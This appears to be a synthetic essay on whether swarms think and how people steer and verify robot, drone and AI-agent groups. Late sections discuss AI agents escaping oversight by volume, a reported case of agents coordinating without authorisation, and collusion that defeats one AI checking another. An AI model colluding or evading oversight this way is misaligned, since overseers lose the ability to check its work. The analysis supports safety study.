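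A group can pass a consistency test too easily if one operator answers every question for it, because the consistency is then the operator's. A group can also fail unfairly, since people contradict themselves and still think. A honeybee swarm gives the test little to check. Each scout combines size, entrance and height into one judgement of a site, and the swarm decides only where to live, so it has no separate verdicts that could conflict.

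A group that noticed its own contradictions would provide stronger evidence of unity. List and Pettit describe a procedure in which members vote on one question at a time, compare each result with earlier ones, and decide together which verdict to give up when two conflict. Language-model agents could follow this procedure, and a researcher could check whether they would do so without being told to.

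### Understanding without a member who understands

A group might pass all these tests without experiencing anything. Philosophers call a being phenomenally conscious if it has subjective experiences, such as the taste of honey or the feeling of pain. Researchers who attribute thought to swarms often make no claim about whether swarms have such experiences. *Computing Networks* (2010) calls swarms cognitive because they know how to forage and build nests, but explicitly avoids attributing a mind or consciousness to them.

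John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from a 1980 paper, concerns understanding, which lies somewhere between thought and experience. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself in a room with a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to send out in response to the ones that come in. People outside think a native speaker is answering. He concludes that following a program is not enough for understanding, because he follows one without understanding any Chinese.

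According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of the system, and he, the rulebook and the notes together understand Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rulebook and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would contain two minds, only one of which understood Chinese.

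The systems reply is right that a whole can understand something that none of its parts does. People understand Chinese, for example, although none of their neurons do. This removes an objection to minds in swarms, but the claim that a particular swarm understands something still needs evidence.

Douglas Hofstadter pictured such a swarm in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979). An anteater converses with an ant colony called Aunt Hillary by drawing trails in the soil and reading the trails the ants make in response. The ants don't understand the conversation. A storm had scattered an earlier colony, and the surviving ants regrouped into Aunt Hillary, who has a quite different personality. The colony's mind therefore depends more on how the ants are organised than on which ants they are. The story makes the idea easier to imagine, but no real colony converses.

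### Nations and other large groups

Block's *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978) used an imagined nation to argue against functionalism, the view that something is a mental state because of its causes and effects. He imagined giving a billion people two-way radios and having each do the job of one neuron, so that together they controlled an artificial body. If functionalism is true and the nation reproduces the organisation of a brain closely enough, the nation should feel pain when the body is injured. Block found this very hard to believe. His opponents answer that brains feel pain, even though it is just as hard to see how a mass of neurons could.

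Schwitzgebel thinks that materialists, who hold that consciousness depends on how matter is organised, should take group consciousness seriously. He imagines slow visitors from Antares whose heads and humps contain ten million insects instead of neurons. The insects' interactions produce everything the visitors say and do. Schwitzgebel argues that a materialist who accepts that rabbits are conscious, and that these visitors would be, has no good reason to rule out consciousness in a group of people just because its members are physically separate.

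Schwitzgebel then argues that the United States has the features that materialists usually consider important. It pursues goals, responds to threats and monitors itself, for instance through a census. It also exchanges a great deal of information internally. A brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 10¹⁴ connections. The country has about 3 × 10⁸ people, and each person's eye has about 10⁸ light-sensitive cells. If one three-hundredth of what these cells receive comes from other people, the country also has 10¹⁴ connections. He admits that people ignore most of what they see, and that a download would not be conscious however much data it contained.

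The philosopher Hilary Putnam had ruled out such cases in 1965 by stipulating that nothing that feels pain can have parts that feel pain separately. He wanted to exclude "swarms of bees as single pain-feelers". Block objected that if tiny conscious creatures took over the work of a person's neurons, Putnam's rule would imply that she was unconscious, even though her behaviour stayed the same. Roelofs (2019), in *Anty-Nesting and Anty-Combination*, also argues that conscious ants would not prevent their colony from being conscious, but does not claim that ants or colonies are conscious.

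Schwitzgebel reports other objections from his correspondence. Dennett thought calling the United States conscious was misleading because the country is so unlike a person. Chalmers suggested, without endorsing the idea, that the country might lack consciousness because its abilities come mostly from those of its citizens and only slightly from their interactions. Schwitzgebel illustrates this idea with the extreme case of a mammoth's body steered by two little people chatting inside it. Chalmers's suggestion bears directly on language-model agents, since each is already capable on its own.

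In *How a Materialist Can Deny That the United States is Probably Conscious*, Kammerer (2015) proposed a principle meant to let materialists accept conscious aliens but reject a conscious nation. Schwitzgebel replied in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?* that the principle seems made up for the purpose and may not even exclude existing groups.

His own argument gives little reason to think a bee swarm is conscious. A few hundred scouts that dance and butt heads exchange far less information than a rabbit's neurons do. The argument might apply better to the whole colony, including every bee's brain, but then it would face Chalmers's worry that those brains do most of the processing.

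### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed integrated information theory, which offers a way to decide which level of a system is conscious. He starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being structured and specific, and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. The theory's main quantity, Φ (phi), measures how much of the cause and effect within a system would disappear if the system were divided into separate parts.

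When one integrated system contains another, the theory's exclusion postulate allows only the one with the higher Φ to be conscious. If a bee's brain had a Φ of 10 and the swarm a Φ of 3 (both numbers are invented), the theory would count each bee as conscious but not the swarm. The same reasoning rules out consciousness in a group of people whose brains are far more integrated than their conversations. Tononi defends the postulate by arguing that we shouldn't assume more conscious beings than necessary.

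But if better communication raised the swarm's Φ to 11, the swarm would become conscious and every bee would lose consciousness. Schwitzgebel argues that, with enough voters and ballot questions, an electorate might likewise become more integrated than a human brain. One more postal vote could then make all the voters unconscious, though they would go on talking as before. He finds it hard to believe that so much could depend on one ballot.

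In *What is it like to be a group agent?*, List (2018) accepts that companies and states can be agents but draws on integrated information theory to argue tentatively that they have no experiences. A company needs only moderate communication to form consistent judgements and act on them, which leaves it much less integrated than any employee's brain. *What it might be like to be a group agent* replies that groups could in principle become integrated enough to have experiences, though these would probably differ greatly from their members'. Someone could accept either position and still doubt that any existing swarm is conscious.

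### Using ants to test the theories

Friedman and Søvik (2019), in *The ant colony as a test for scientific theories of consciousness*, don't try to decide whether colonies are conscious. They use colonies to examine the theories, much as a cook whose scales give two weights for the same bag of flour stops weighing flour and checks the scales. For each theory, they ask whether a colony would count as conscious, and whether the theory's supporters could accept the answer:

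- **Brain anatomy.** Theories that tie consciousness to particular brain structures exclude colonies from the start, and have just as little to say about computers.
- **Brain rhythms.** Some theories look for coordinated rhythms among neurons. Colonies have collective rhythms too, lasting from seconds to seasons, so supporters must either include colonies or explain why slower rhythms don't count.
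- **A sense of space.** Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argue that insects have experiences because their brains build a unified picture of the world from the animal's position. Colonies exploit the space around them efficiently, and spatial illusions can fool them. But Barron and Klein also require central processing, and Friedman and Søvik find it unclear what that means or why it matters.
- **Mood.** Researchers have found that honeybees in an agitated state respond more pessimistically to an ambiguous cue. Friedman and Søvik suggest training a whole colony to forage more after one cue and less after another, then disturbing it and presenting a cue in between. Nobody had tried this when they wrote.

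Friedman and Søvik also take integrated information theory to favour a conscious colony, because a working colony should have a higher Φ than the same workers kept apart. But almost any colony would, since workers kept apart integrate nothing with each other. Under the theory's exclusion postulate, the colony must instead have a higher Φ than a single worker's brain. That seems unlikely, since neurons are much more tightly connected than ants, but Friedman and Søvik note that nobody has calculated Φ for any real biological system.

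The theories lead to different conclusions about colonies, and no observation yet shows which is right. Evidence of pessimism in a colony, for instance, would persuade only people who already accept pessimism as a sign of feeling in a single bee.

### The tests applied to three groups

In this table, each drone photographs its own square and exchanges nothing with the others, the bees are choosing a nest, and the language-model agents are ordinary programs that send each other messages. Supporters of integrated information theory generally expect conventional computers to have a very low Φ, whatever software they run.

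| Test | 100 drones working in parallel | Honeybee swarm | Group of language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing-style test | Fails once something unplanned happens | Cannot converse; result of a wordless version unknown | Could probably pass, but so could one agent |
| Intentional stance | Fails, because no drone covers for a lost one | Passes when the sites differ in quality | Passes if the agents pool their facts; whether they have goals of their own is unknown |
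| Definition by Jørgensen and colleagues | Fails, because the flight plans are fixed | Seems to fail within a single move | Unknown |
| Rational unity | Does not apply, because the group makes no judgements | Hardly applies, because it settles one question | Unknown; depends on how they combine their judgements |
| Experience, if brain-like organisation is enough | No | Unknown; theories disagree | Unknown |
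| Experience, under integrated information theory | No | Probably not; Φ unknown | Probably not; Φ unknown |

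## How people steer a swarm

A commander can steer a swarm without first deciding whether it thinks. She wants a result from the whole group, such as a thorough search of a valley, but engineers can program only its individual members. They might program each drone to stay 50 metres from its neighbours, which spreads the group over the valley. But the outermost drones have neighbours on only one side, so the same rule can push them over the ridge and out of the search area.

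Zhu, Oguz and colleagues (2024) say in *Self-organizing Nervous Systems for Robot Swarms* that this gap between the members' rules and the group's behaviour is one reason robot swarms have been slow to leave the laboratory. Even experienced researchers often need long trial and error to produce one slightly new behaviour, and combining several behaviours is also difficult. It is hard to predict what the group will do if its surroundings change unexpectedly.

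### Influencing the whole group

The most direct method is to change the members' rules, or just the settings within them, as Verdoucq and colleagues did to switch their drones between a loose group and a tight school. This works well if someone already knows which settings produce which behaviour. The new settings also have to reach every drone, or part of the group will keep following the old ones.

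An operator can instead broadcast a goal and leave the rest to the local rules. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012), in *Investigating Neglect Benevolence and Communication Latency During Human-Swarm Interaction*, had people send a direction of travel to 40 simulated robots. Each robot's estimate of that direction was off by a random amount, often by tens of degrees. Every two seconds it averaged its heading with those of the neighbours it could sense within four metres, so the errors partly cancelled out. If a chain of neighbours connects the whole group, all the robots end up going the same way, though usually not in exactly the direction the operator intended.

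People can also steer a swarm by altering its surroundings. *Commanding the Swarm* (Scharre, 2015) suggests that a commander could place simulated pheromones on the battlefield to make targets attractive and threats repellent. In the valley, she could mark the northern end of the drones' shared map as unsearched, and drones would go there without being ordered individually. But she could not choose which drones responded, and she would have to remove the mark afterwards.

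### Steering through a few leaders

An operator who can reach only some members may still be able to guide the rest. Couzin, Krause and colleagues (2005), in *Effective leadership and decision-making in animal groups on the move*, simulated groups in which a few members knew where to go. The others had no preferred direction and could not tell who the informed members were. All of them followed the usual flocking rules, and each informed member then adjusted its direction as follows:

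```
new direction = (d + ω·g) / |d + ω·g|
```

Here d is the direction it would take from its neighbours' movements alone, g is the direction it prefers, and both are arrows of length one. Dividing the sum by its length gives another arrow of length one. The weight ω (omega) sets how much the preference counts. If a drone's neighbours are leading it east and it prefers north, it turns about 27° towards north with ω = 0.5 and 45° with ω = 1.

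Larger groups needed a smaller proportion of informed members to guide them accurately. Couzin and colleagues note that about 5% of the bees in a honeybee swarm can guide the rest to a new nest. In a swarm of 6,000, that is still 300 bees.

In simulated groups of 50 with five informed members, a higher weight ω made the group's direction more accurate but also made the group more likely to split, because the leaders pulled harder and left their followers behind. The weight mattered much less when only one member or half the group was informed.

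Couzin and colleagues also gave the leaders conflicting aims. In groups of 100, five members preferred one direction and five another. If the two directions were similar, the group took the average. If they were very different, the group chose one at random, but adding a sixth member to one side made the group follow that side. Two operators who each steer a few drones could therefore get a compromise that neither wants. If one steers slightly left of a tower and the other slightly right, the swarm may fly straight at it.

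Leaders can also get lost or break down. In one earlier robot experiment, ordinary robots stopped at a gathering site only if an informed robot there was signalling its presence. *Controlling Robot Swarm Aggregation through a Minority of Informed Robots* (2022) notes that this makes the swarm more vulnerable to losing informed robots. The robots gathered just as effectively with a simpler rule, under which informed and ordinary robots communicate in the same way.

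### Four ways to arrange command

Scharre distinguishes four ways of organising a swarm, from most to least centralised. Under central control, the drones report to one planner, which assigns each a task. In a hierarchy, squad leaders direct the drones and take orders from a higher level. In consensus coordination, the drones vote or hold an auction in which, for example, the drone best placed to reach a sector gets it. In emergent coordination, they react to each other's movements or to marks left by other drones, as flocking birds and ants do.

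He does not grade all four on every quality, so some of these entries follow from how each arrangement works:

| Arrangement | Speed | Communication load | Tolerance of losses | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central | Quick to find a good plan, slower to react to local surprises | High | Poor if the planner or its links fail | High |
| Hierarchical | Quick to plan; squad leaders can react on the spot | High, but spread over several levels | Depends on whether another drone can replace a lost leader | Fairly high |
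| By consensus | Needs time for votes or bids | Can be low | Good while enough drones can exchange messages | Moderate, since the procedure is known but not the result |
| Emergent | Quick local reactions, but a good overall solution may take time | Lowest; may need no messages | Good, since no drone is indispensable | Lowest |

An arrangement can be fast at assigning tasks but slow to react to changes, or the reverse. A central planner can divide a valley among twelve drones in one calculation. But if smoke suddenly fills one sector, the drone there may have to report it and wait for a new task, whereas drones that react locally can turn away at once.

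Jamming radio messages can disrupt a swarm that votes, but not one whose drones coordinate only by watching each other. Scharre adds that a fully decentralised swarm has no central controller that an enemy could attack to cripple or hijack it all at once. But decentralisation also means a commander may not know in advance what the swarm's members will do.

He expects the best choice to depend on the task, the radio links and the consequences of a mistake, and he suggests combining arrangements. People could set the strategy, a central program could assign groups to areas, and the drones in each group could coordinate by reacting to each other.

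### Robots that form a temporary hierarchy

Zhu and colleagues built robots that form a hierarchy when they need one. Each robot starts as the "brain" of a group of one, with a plan of the formation to build. When two groups meet, each tries to recruit the other, and if one succeeds, they merge under a single brain. Each robot communicates only with its direct neighbours in the hierarchy, passing sensor information up and movement instructions down. It can briefly depart from its own instructions to avoid an obstacle.

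The team tested up to 12 real robots, both small wheeled robots and quadcopters, on five missions. In one mission, the robots reached a wall with two openings. Those that sensed an opening voted according to its size, and the first to propose the winning opening became the new brain. The group chose the larger opening in all five trials with real robots. Nobody controlled the robots remotely, but the researchers had designed the mission's goals and the range of possible behaviours beforehand.

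If a brain fails, the nearest robot takes over with the same plan and goals. In simulations with 65 robots, each robot had a two-thirds chance of breaking down, and the survivors reorganised and continued in every trial. After a 30-second loss of all radio communication, the group never left more than three robots behind. In tests with real robots, though, the wheeled robots depended on the quadcopters above them, and some lost contact with the group when a quadcopter failed.

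Group size was also a limit. Simulated groups of up to 125 robots always formed their hierarchy within the time allowed, but groups of 220 to 250 failed in about a fifth of trials.

While one robot directs the rest, the group is not a swarm in the strict sense. It keeps much of a swarm's resilience because any robot can become the brain. An operator could address just that robot, though the experiments did not include an operator. They tested only breakdowns that left robots unable to communicate, see or move. A brain that kept working but gave wrong instructions might do more damage than one that stopped, because the other robots would follow those instructions.

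### One commander and a hundred vehicles

A person who steers each drone separately soon runs out of attention. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) answer "Yes!" to the question in their title, *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, based on the last field exercise of DARPA's OFFSET programme, held in November 2021 at a US Army urban training site. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset that showed a model of the site, and chose tactics such as surveying a building. Software could then select suitable vehicles nearby. On the main days, the team used roughly 80 to 90 real drones and ground vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones.

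Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Every five seconds an algorithm used these data to estimate the commander's workload on a scale from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (about 3%) were in the overload range.

The overloads depended less on the number of vehicles than one might expect. On the day important visitors watched, the commander launched as many vehicles as possible and hurried to free those that had blocked each other. During the 35-minute visit, 16% of estimates showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards. The longest overload in the study lasted four minutes and 15 seconds and occurred the next day, before the main launch, when the radio network kept failing and the commander was struggling to issue orders.

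One commander felt "red lined" when he could not trust the software to select vehicles. It would assign real drones to tasks meant for simulated ones, so he had to pick the simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger people near the launch area. Adams told The Engineer, in *100-strong swarm of autonomous robots can be controlled by one person*, that a commander should be able to select a "play" and make minor adjustments, but when the software is unreliable, the commander also has to select the vehicles.

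The study had only two commanders, who had both helped develop the system and worked on it for four years. The headset had no eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues used an existing model to estimate the workload from watching the display. One commander considered watching the display the largest part of his workload, so the estimates may have missed some overloads. However, stress seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload.

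The commanders also had a lot of help from people who swapped batteries, watched for danger and looked after the vehicles. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a different OFFSET team that divided the work among five roles, including an engineer who monitored the vehicles and the network. Claims that one operator controlled many drones, such as those made for the 2026 demonstrations, are therefore hard to assess without knowing how many other people were involved.

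Under Scharre's classification, most of this was central control. One program turned the commander's orders into instructions for individual vehicles, although the vehicles planned their own routes and sometimes avoided each other directly. The study shows that a trained person with good software can direct about a hundred vehicles, but it gives little evidence about groups whose coordination emerges from their members' interactions.

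A team that plans for little human involvement may find that it needs more. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021) describes a team that planned for very limited human involvement in DARPA contests to explore tunnels and caves. During the first contest, the supervisor noticed that the robots sometimes reported objects in the wrong places, so the team gave the supervisor more ways to intervene. The supervisor's workload rose substantially as the fleet grew, until the team improved the display and the workload fell.

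### Orders that come too early

Robots that work independently usually do worse the longer their operator ignores them, so she should attend to each one promptly. But a swarm may need time to settle after an order, and a second order can disturb it before the first has taken effect. Walker and colleagues call the benefit of leaving the swarm alone "neglect benevolence".

Suppose four of their robots are in a line and the operator tells them to go north. Because of their compass errors, they set off at 60° and 30° east of north and 30° and 40° west of it. Every two seconds, each robot takes the average of its own heading and those of the robots next to it. This is the angle between the two robots that disagree most:

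| Seconds after the first order | The operator waits | The operator repeats the order at 6 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100° | 100° |
| 2 | 80° | 80° |
| 4 | 57° | 57° |
| 6 | 42° | 100° |
| 8 | 30° | 80° |
| 10 | 22° | 57° |
| 12 | 16° | 42° |

Repeating the order gives the robots no new information, but it sends each one back to its first, mistaken heading. If an operator repeats it every six seconds, the spread of their headings will never fall below 42°. If she waits, they all settle on 4° east of north. The robots also drift apart while their headings differ, and one that loses sight of its neighbours can no longer correct its error.

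In the experiment, 21 people guided the 40 simulated robots around a square field containing 40 hidden targets. A target counted as found only when at least six robots detected it at once, so keeping the group together helped. Each person did the task with no delay, with a delay of ten seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Average per mission | No delay | Delay | Delay with predictions |
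|---|---|---|---|
| Orders to change direction | 27.8 | 17.8 | 18.9 |
| Connectedness of the swarm | 0.084 | 0.111 | 0.116 |
| Targets found | 19.9 | 16.7 | 18.9 |

The delay made people wait to see what an order had done, so they gave fewer orders, and the swarm stayed better connected. But they found fewer targets, because they were steering with old information. With predictions, they found about as many targets as without delay, while giving a third fewer orders. The experiment shows that waiting kept the swarm connected, but not that it improved the final result. Testing whether waiting improves the result would require telling some operators to wait while showing all of them the robots without delay.

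The mathematical evidence is stronger but narrower. Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that the effect exists for a class of linear systems and gave a method for calculating the best time to give an order. Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015), in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, found that people can learn to come close to the best timing. Displays that made it easy to see how closely the robots agreed could improve people's performance. For the four robots in the line, such a display might show the angle in the table, with advice to wait until it is small.

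None of this is a reason to delay an emergency stop. Each of Walker and colleagues' robots could obey an order to stop by switching off its motors, without first having to agree with the others.

### Checking a swarm before using it

Engineers can test a swarm thousands of times in simulation without breaking anything. If 1,000 independent simulated flights produce no collision, engineers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of such flights would end in one. That confidence applies only to simulated conditions. In the OFFSET exercise, the simulated vehicles always carried out their tasks and never blocked each other, but when many real vehicles launched at once, a large number typically got stuck.

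Probabilistic model checking uses a calculation to cover every possible course of events in a simplified model, rather than a sample of flights. An engineer lists the states a drone can be in, such as searching, returning and charging, and the probability that it moves from one to another in each minute. A program can then calculate, for example, the exact probability that fewer than five drones will be searching an hour from now.

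The number of possible combinations grows very quickly with the number of drones. Twenty drones with three states each can be in 3²⁰ combinations, or about 3.5 billion. If the drones are identical and the engineer counts only how many are in each state, 231 combinations remain. But these counts leave out where each drone is, so the model may have to assume that any drone is equally likely to meet any other, as the honeybee equations do. The program will also give a precise but wrong answer if the model's probabilities are wrong, for example if real batteries run down twice as fast as the engineer assumed.

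A mathematical proof has the same limitation. Zhu and colleagues proved that the robots in their hierarchy will reach and keep their assigned positions if they measure distances perfectly. Real robots measure distances imperfectly, so the team also needed experiments.

Field trials can reveal problems that nobody thought to model. At one OFFSET exercise, cold weather interfered with the commander's hand controllers, and at a later one the commanders kept them warm inside their clothes. On a day with gusts of 28 miles per hour, older-model drones began to fall from the sky. Adams and colleagues suspect the wind but could not rule out a hardware fault or a badly configured sensor.

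But trials are slow and expensive, so engineers can't run many. For most of their missions, Zhu and colleagues ran each version five times with real robots and 50 times in simulation. By the same 95% standard, 50 successes in 50 simulated runs rule out a failure rate above about 6%, but five successes in five real runs rule out only rates above 45%. Even a long series of successes in calm weather is little evidence that a swarm will work in a storm, or against an enemy who sends false messages.

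Engineers can combine the methods by measuring in trials how often drones lose contact or run out of power, then using those figures in the simulator and model checker. If a later trial differs greatly from the predictions, they know the model has left something out.

### When fewer links work better

*When less is more* (Talamali, Saha, Marshall and Reina, 2021) reports that robot swarms adapt better to changes when their communication is constrained. Giving the robots more radio links may therefore not fix a swarm that responds too slowly or behaves unexpectedly.

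When robots communicate widely, an outdated majority can suppress new information. In a simplified example, 50 robots have agreed on site A, but two of them, near site B, discover that B has become the better choice. If every robot hears all the others and adopts the most common opinion, the two hear 48 robots favouring A and give up B. If each robot hears only its nearest neighbours, the two can support each other long enough to persuade a third, and more robots may then visit B and see for themselves.

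More links also help robots agree sooner. Walker and colleagues' robots settle on a heading faster when each can sense more neighbours, which a swarm needs when it has to turn quickly. But the same links can make the swarm slow to change a decision, so the best number of links depends on how often the situation changes.

Air University's *Designing for Doctrine* criticises the military assumption that more information is always better, and warns that people can come to rely too much on a constant flow of data. *Active Matter as a framework for living systems-inspired Robophysics* (2025) recommends limiting what robots transmit, when and to whom, according to the task. One reason is that communication uses resources and can be unreliable, since more robots in one place compete for the same radio channels.

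A designer who wants more control can handle orders differently from the drones' reports. An order to stop should reach every drone as directly as possible, because there is no benefit in making it a group decision. Reports about which site is best may need to travel only a short distance. Before adding links between drones, she can test whether the swarm still leaves a poor site when a few drones find a better one.

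## Whether emergent behaviour defeats human control

An operator who steers a swarm with a goal, a mark on a map or a few leaders does not decide what each member will do. Critics of military swarms often conclude that she has no real control over it. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A swarm's behaviour is emergent.
2. Nobody can predict emergent behaviour.
3. Nobody can control what they cannot predict.
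4. Therefore nobody can control a swarm.

Hälterlein collects several versions of this argument. The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, wrote that it would be difficult to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission. According to another of his sources, even the smallest change to a swarm has an uncertain effect on the whole. A third describes a hypothetical swarm that governs itself so completely that nobody can control it from outside any more. Hälterlein writes that, in the worst case, a swarm could kill civilians or friendly troops.

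### Forecasting a swarm

The first premise is too broad, because only some properties of a swarm are weakly emergent, meaning people can derive them only by simulation. Each drone's position in ten minutes may be such a property, but the farthest it can travel in that time is not. A drone that flies at 15 metres per second and has 20 minutes of battery life can't get more than 18 kilometres from its launch point in still air, whatever its neighbours do.

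Operators can also make statistical forecasts of weakly emergent behaviour. Suppose that each of 100 drones is equally likely to be in the northern or southern half of a valley, independently of the rest. Nobody can predict which half a given drone will be in, but there is a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 drones will be in the northern half. If the drones copy each other, they may instead all crowd into one half, with equal chances of north and south. That forecast is less precise, but an operator who needs both halves searched can learn from it that the drones are copying each other too much.

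Hälterlein points out that even in a computer simulation, the same scenario can turn out very differently depending on the swarm's initial state, so an engineer who wants a forecast has to look at the range of results from many starting positions.

An operator may know how often a swarm goes wrong without knowing whether it will go wrong today. The same is true of a gunner, who knows roughly how widely shells scatter around the target but not where the next one will land. Whether he has enough control depends on how wide the scatter is and what else is nearby.

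### Control without exact prediction

A shepherd herding sheep down a hill with a dog can't tell which way any of them will bolt. She watches the flock, sends the dog to whichever side is spreading out, and watches again. She corrects errors as they appear instead of predicting them, which engineers call feedback. At night she shuts the flock in a walled field, which holds them even if she knows nothing about sheep.

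A drone's equivalent of the wall is a limit in its own autopilot, such as a block on crossing a boundary or on releasing a weapon without a code from the operator. If no message from another drone can override this limit, interactions within the swarm can't override it either. The limit can still fail for other reasons. For example, jamming can cause an error in the drone's position estimate, and the drone may then cross the boundary while its autopilot still places it inside.

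Military writers have long thought of control in this way. Hälterlein quotes a publication from a Pentagon research programme on command and control, which describes control as keeping behaviour within acceptable bounds and says that people can do this only indirectly in a complex adaptive system. Major John Schmitt, who led the revision of the US Marine Corps' command manual, went further, saying the aim was to keep the whole organisation "surfing on the edge of being 'out of control'", where it is most adaptive. That may be good advice for a headquarters, but it is harder to accept for armed drones above a town. Even Arquilla and Ronfeldt, who promoted swarming as a military doctrine, doubted that a swarm force should do without central strategic control. They thought someone had to keep an overview of the whole situation, which they called "topsight".

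Feedback works only if the operator can see an error and correct it in time. In *The Question of Swarms Control*, Verbruggen (2019) argues that operators often can't, because their links to the swarm are slow and carry little data, and the swarm itself takes time to respond. She says swarms may therefore be unsuitable for tasks that require constant control or quick decisions, as many military tasks do.

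Suppose a swarm of drones is mistakenly flying at 15 metres per second towards a village 600 metres away, so it will arrive in 40 seconds. The video takes ten seconds to reach the operator, she needs 15 to understand what is happening, and her order takes another ten to reach the drones. They turn back with five seconds, or 75 metres, to spare. At twice the speed, they would reach the village 15 seconds before the order reached them. A boundary programmed into each drone would stop them in either case.

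### What remains of the argument

The argument fails as a general proof, but swarms can still go wrong in ways that neither forecasts nor limits prevent. Some failures are too rare to show up in tests. Even after a thousand simulated flights without a collision, an army could have about 15 collisions in 5,000 missions. It might accept losing a few cheap drones to collisions, but not 15 strikes on the wrong building. Verbruggen adds that errors in emergent swarms are hard to detect and recreate because the members can be in so many combinations of states. Engineers may therefore not know what to repair after an accident.

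Forecasts are also unreliable in conditions that engineers have not tested, and an enemy will look for those. Forecasting is hardest when one swarm meets another. Engineers can simulate their own swarm because they know its rules, but an enemy keeps its rules secret and may change them during the fight. Something similar happened in the American financial markets during the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when share prices fell steeply and recovered within minutes. According to a joint report by two US regulators, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, high-speed trading firms exchanged more than 27,000 futures contracts in 14 seconds, many of them with each other, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then paused trading in these contracts for five seconds, and prices steadied.

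Because all the trades went through the exchange, it could stop the crash without having predicted it. No such institution stands between two hostile swarms. Scharre makes the same comparison and calls the military version a "flash war". Verbruggen also warns that a swarm could start a conflict without attacking anyone. If its own operator has trouble telling what it is doing, foreign observers will find it even harder, and they may mistake an unarmed swarm that strays into their airspace for an attack.

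### Outperforming members and outperforming operators

A group can be more intelligent than its members without being more intelligent than its operator. Some people overlook this when they fear that a swarm will escape control by outwitting the person in charge, rather than by being unpredictable. The ants in the maze, for example, did far better in large teams than alone, but people still found the puzzle easier.

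A group that outperforms its operator at a task does not necessarily escape her control. A chess program that beats its owner still can't stop her from closing the laptop. The group would also need a goal that led it to work around her restrictions, and the knowledge and means to do so, and a swarm can be excellent at searching valleys without having any of these.

A swarm can escape its operator's control without outwitting her if it finishes before she can react or produces more than she can read. If 200 software agents each write one 50-word message a minute, they produce 10,000 words a minute. Keeping up would take 40 people, each reading 250 words a minute. The operator could use another program to summarise the messages, but then her control would depend on what that program left out.

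An operator's advantage over a group also shrinks when the members are capable themselves. A robot that follows three flocking rules adds nothing to the group's understanding of its operator, whereas a single language-model agent may already know more than the operator about the software meant to contain it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that hundreds of software agents coordinated without authorisation in July 2026.

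*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, December 2025) suggests that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, might first appear as a "patchwork" of many agents with different skills and tools. None of the agents would be generally intelligent, but they might pass work to each other much as a firm's accountants, lawyers and engineers do. Tests on one model at a time would then miss the danger, because no single model would have the group's abilities. The paper proposes confining such agents to controlled markets, where people can limit what the agents exchange with each other and with the outside world, keep records and intervene.

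This is a hypothesis about how AI might develop. The evidence that groups of agents gain abilities in this way is mixed, since working together has helped agents with some tasks and hindered them with others. The warning about testing applies even if a patchwork never becomes generally intelligent, because a modest group can still do things that none of its members does alone.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) distinguishes three ways groups of AI systems can fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to coordinate, agents with different goals may come into conflict, and agents may cooperate when people don't want them to, which the report calls collusion. Collusion matters most for control, because people often use one AI system to check another. If one agent writes a program and a second inspects it for hidden faults, the inspection is no safeguard if the two collude.

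### Why checking each member is not enough

Engineers face a composition problem when checking each member does not guarantee that the group is safe. Verbruggen explains that engineers can verify that every drone meets its specification without verifying the swarm. She considers verifying a swarm difficult but "not fundamentally impossible".

Two booksellers on Amazon provided an accidental example in 2011. The biologist Michael Eisen noticed that both were asking more than a million dollars for a textbook about flies, and described what happened in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*. Their prices followed a simple pattern. Once a day, the first seller set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, presumably to be slightly cheaper. The second then set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that it didn't own the book and planned to buy the first seller's copy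 if a customer ordered one. Here is what the two rules do if the second seller starts at $100:

| Day | First seller's price | Second seller's price |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $99.83 | $126.84 |
| 2 | $126.63 | $160.89 |
| 3 | $160.62 | $204.08 |
| 10 | $849 | $1,078 |
| 52 | $18.4 million | $23.4 million |

Anyone testing either rule against a competitor with a fixed price would have found nothing wrong. One rule would have set a price just below the competitor's, and the other a price 27% above it. The fault appears only when the two rules respond to each other. Both prices are then multiplied each day by 0.9983 × 1.270589, a rise of about 27%.

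No one would have needed a simulation to predict this, so it was not weakly emergent. It happened because nobody looked at both rules together. The composition problem can therefore arise even in groups whose behaviour is easy to predict. A price limit would have contained the error even if nobody had noticed it. If either seller had refused to charge more than $200, the other's price could not have risen above about $254.

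Some requirements hold for a group if they hold for each member. If no drone leaves the valley, the swarm doesn't leave it either. Other requirements, such as keeping a road under constant watch or firing no more than five missiles in total, depend on what several drones do together. Twenty drones limited to one missile each could still fire twenty.

An engineer can sometimes turn a limit on the group into limits on its members. To keep a swarm of twenty drones from firing more than five missiles, she could arm only five of them, with one missile each. She could check each drone separately, and the limit would hold even if jamming cut every radio link. But if three of the armed drones crashed, the swarm would have only two missiles left, because the unarmed drones could not replace them. The swarm would be safer but would lose some of the adaptability that made it attractive.

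### Meaningful human control

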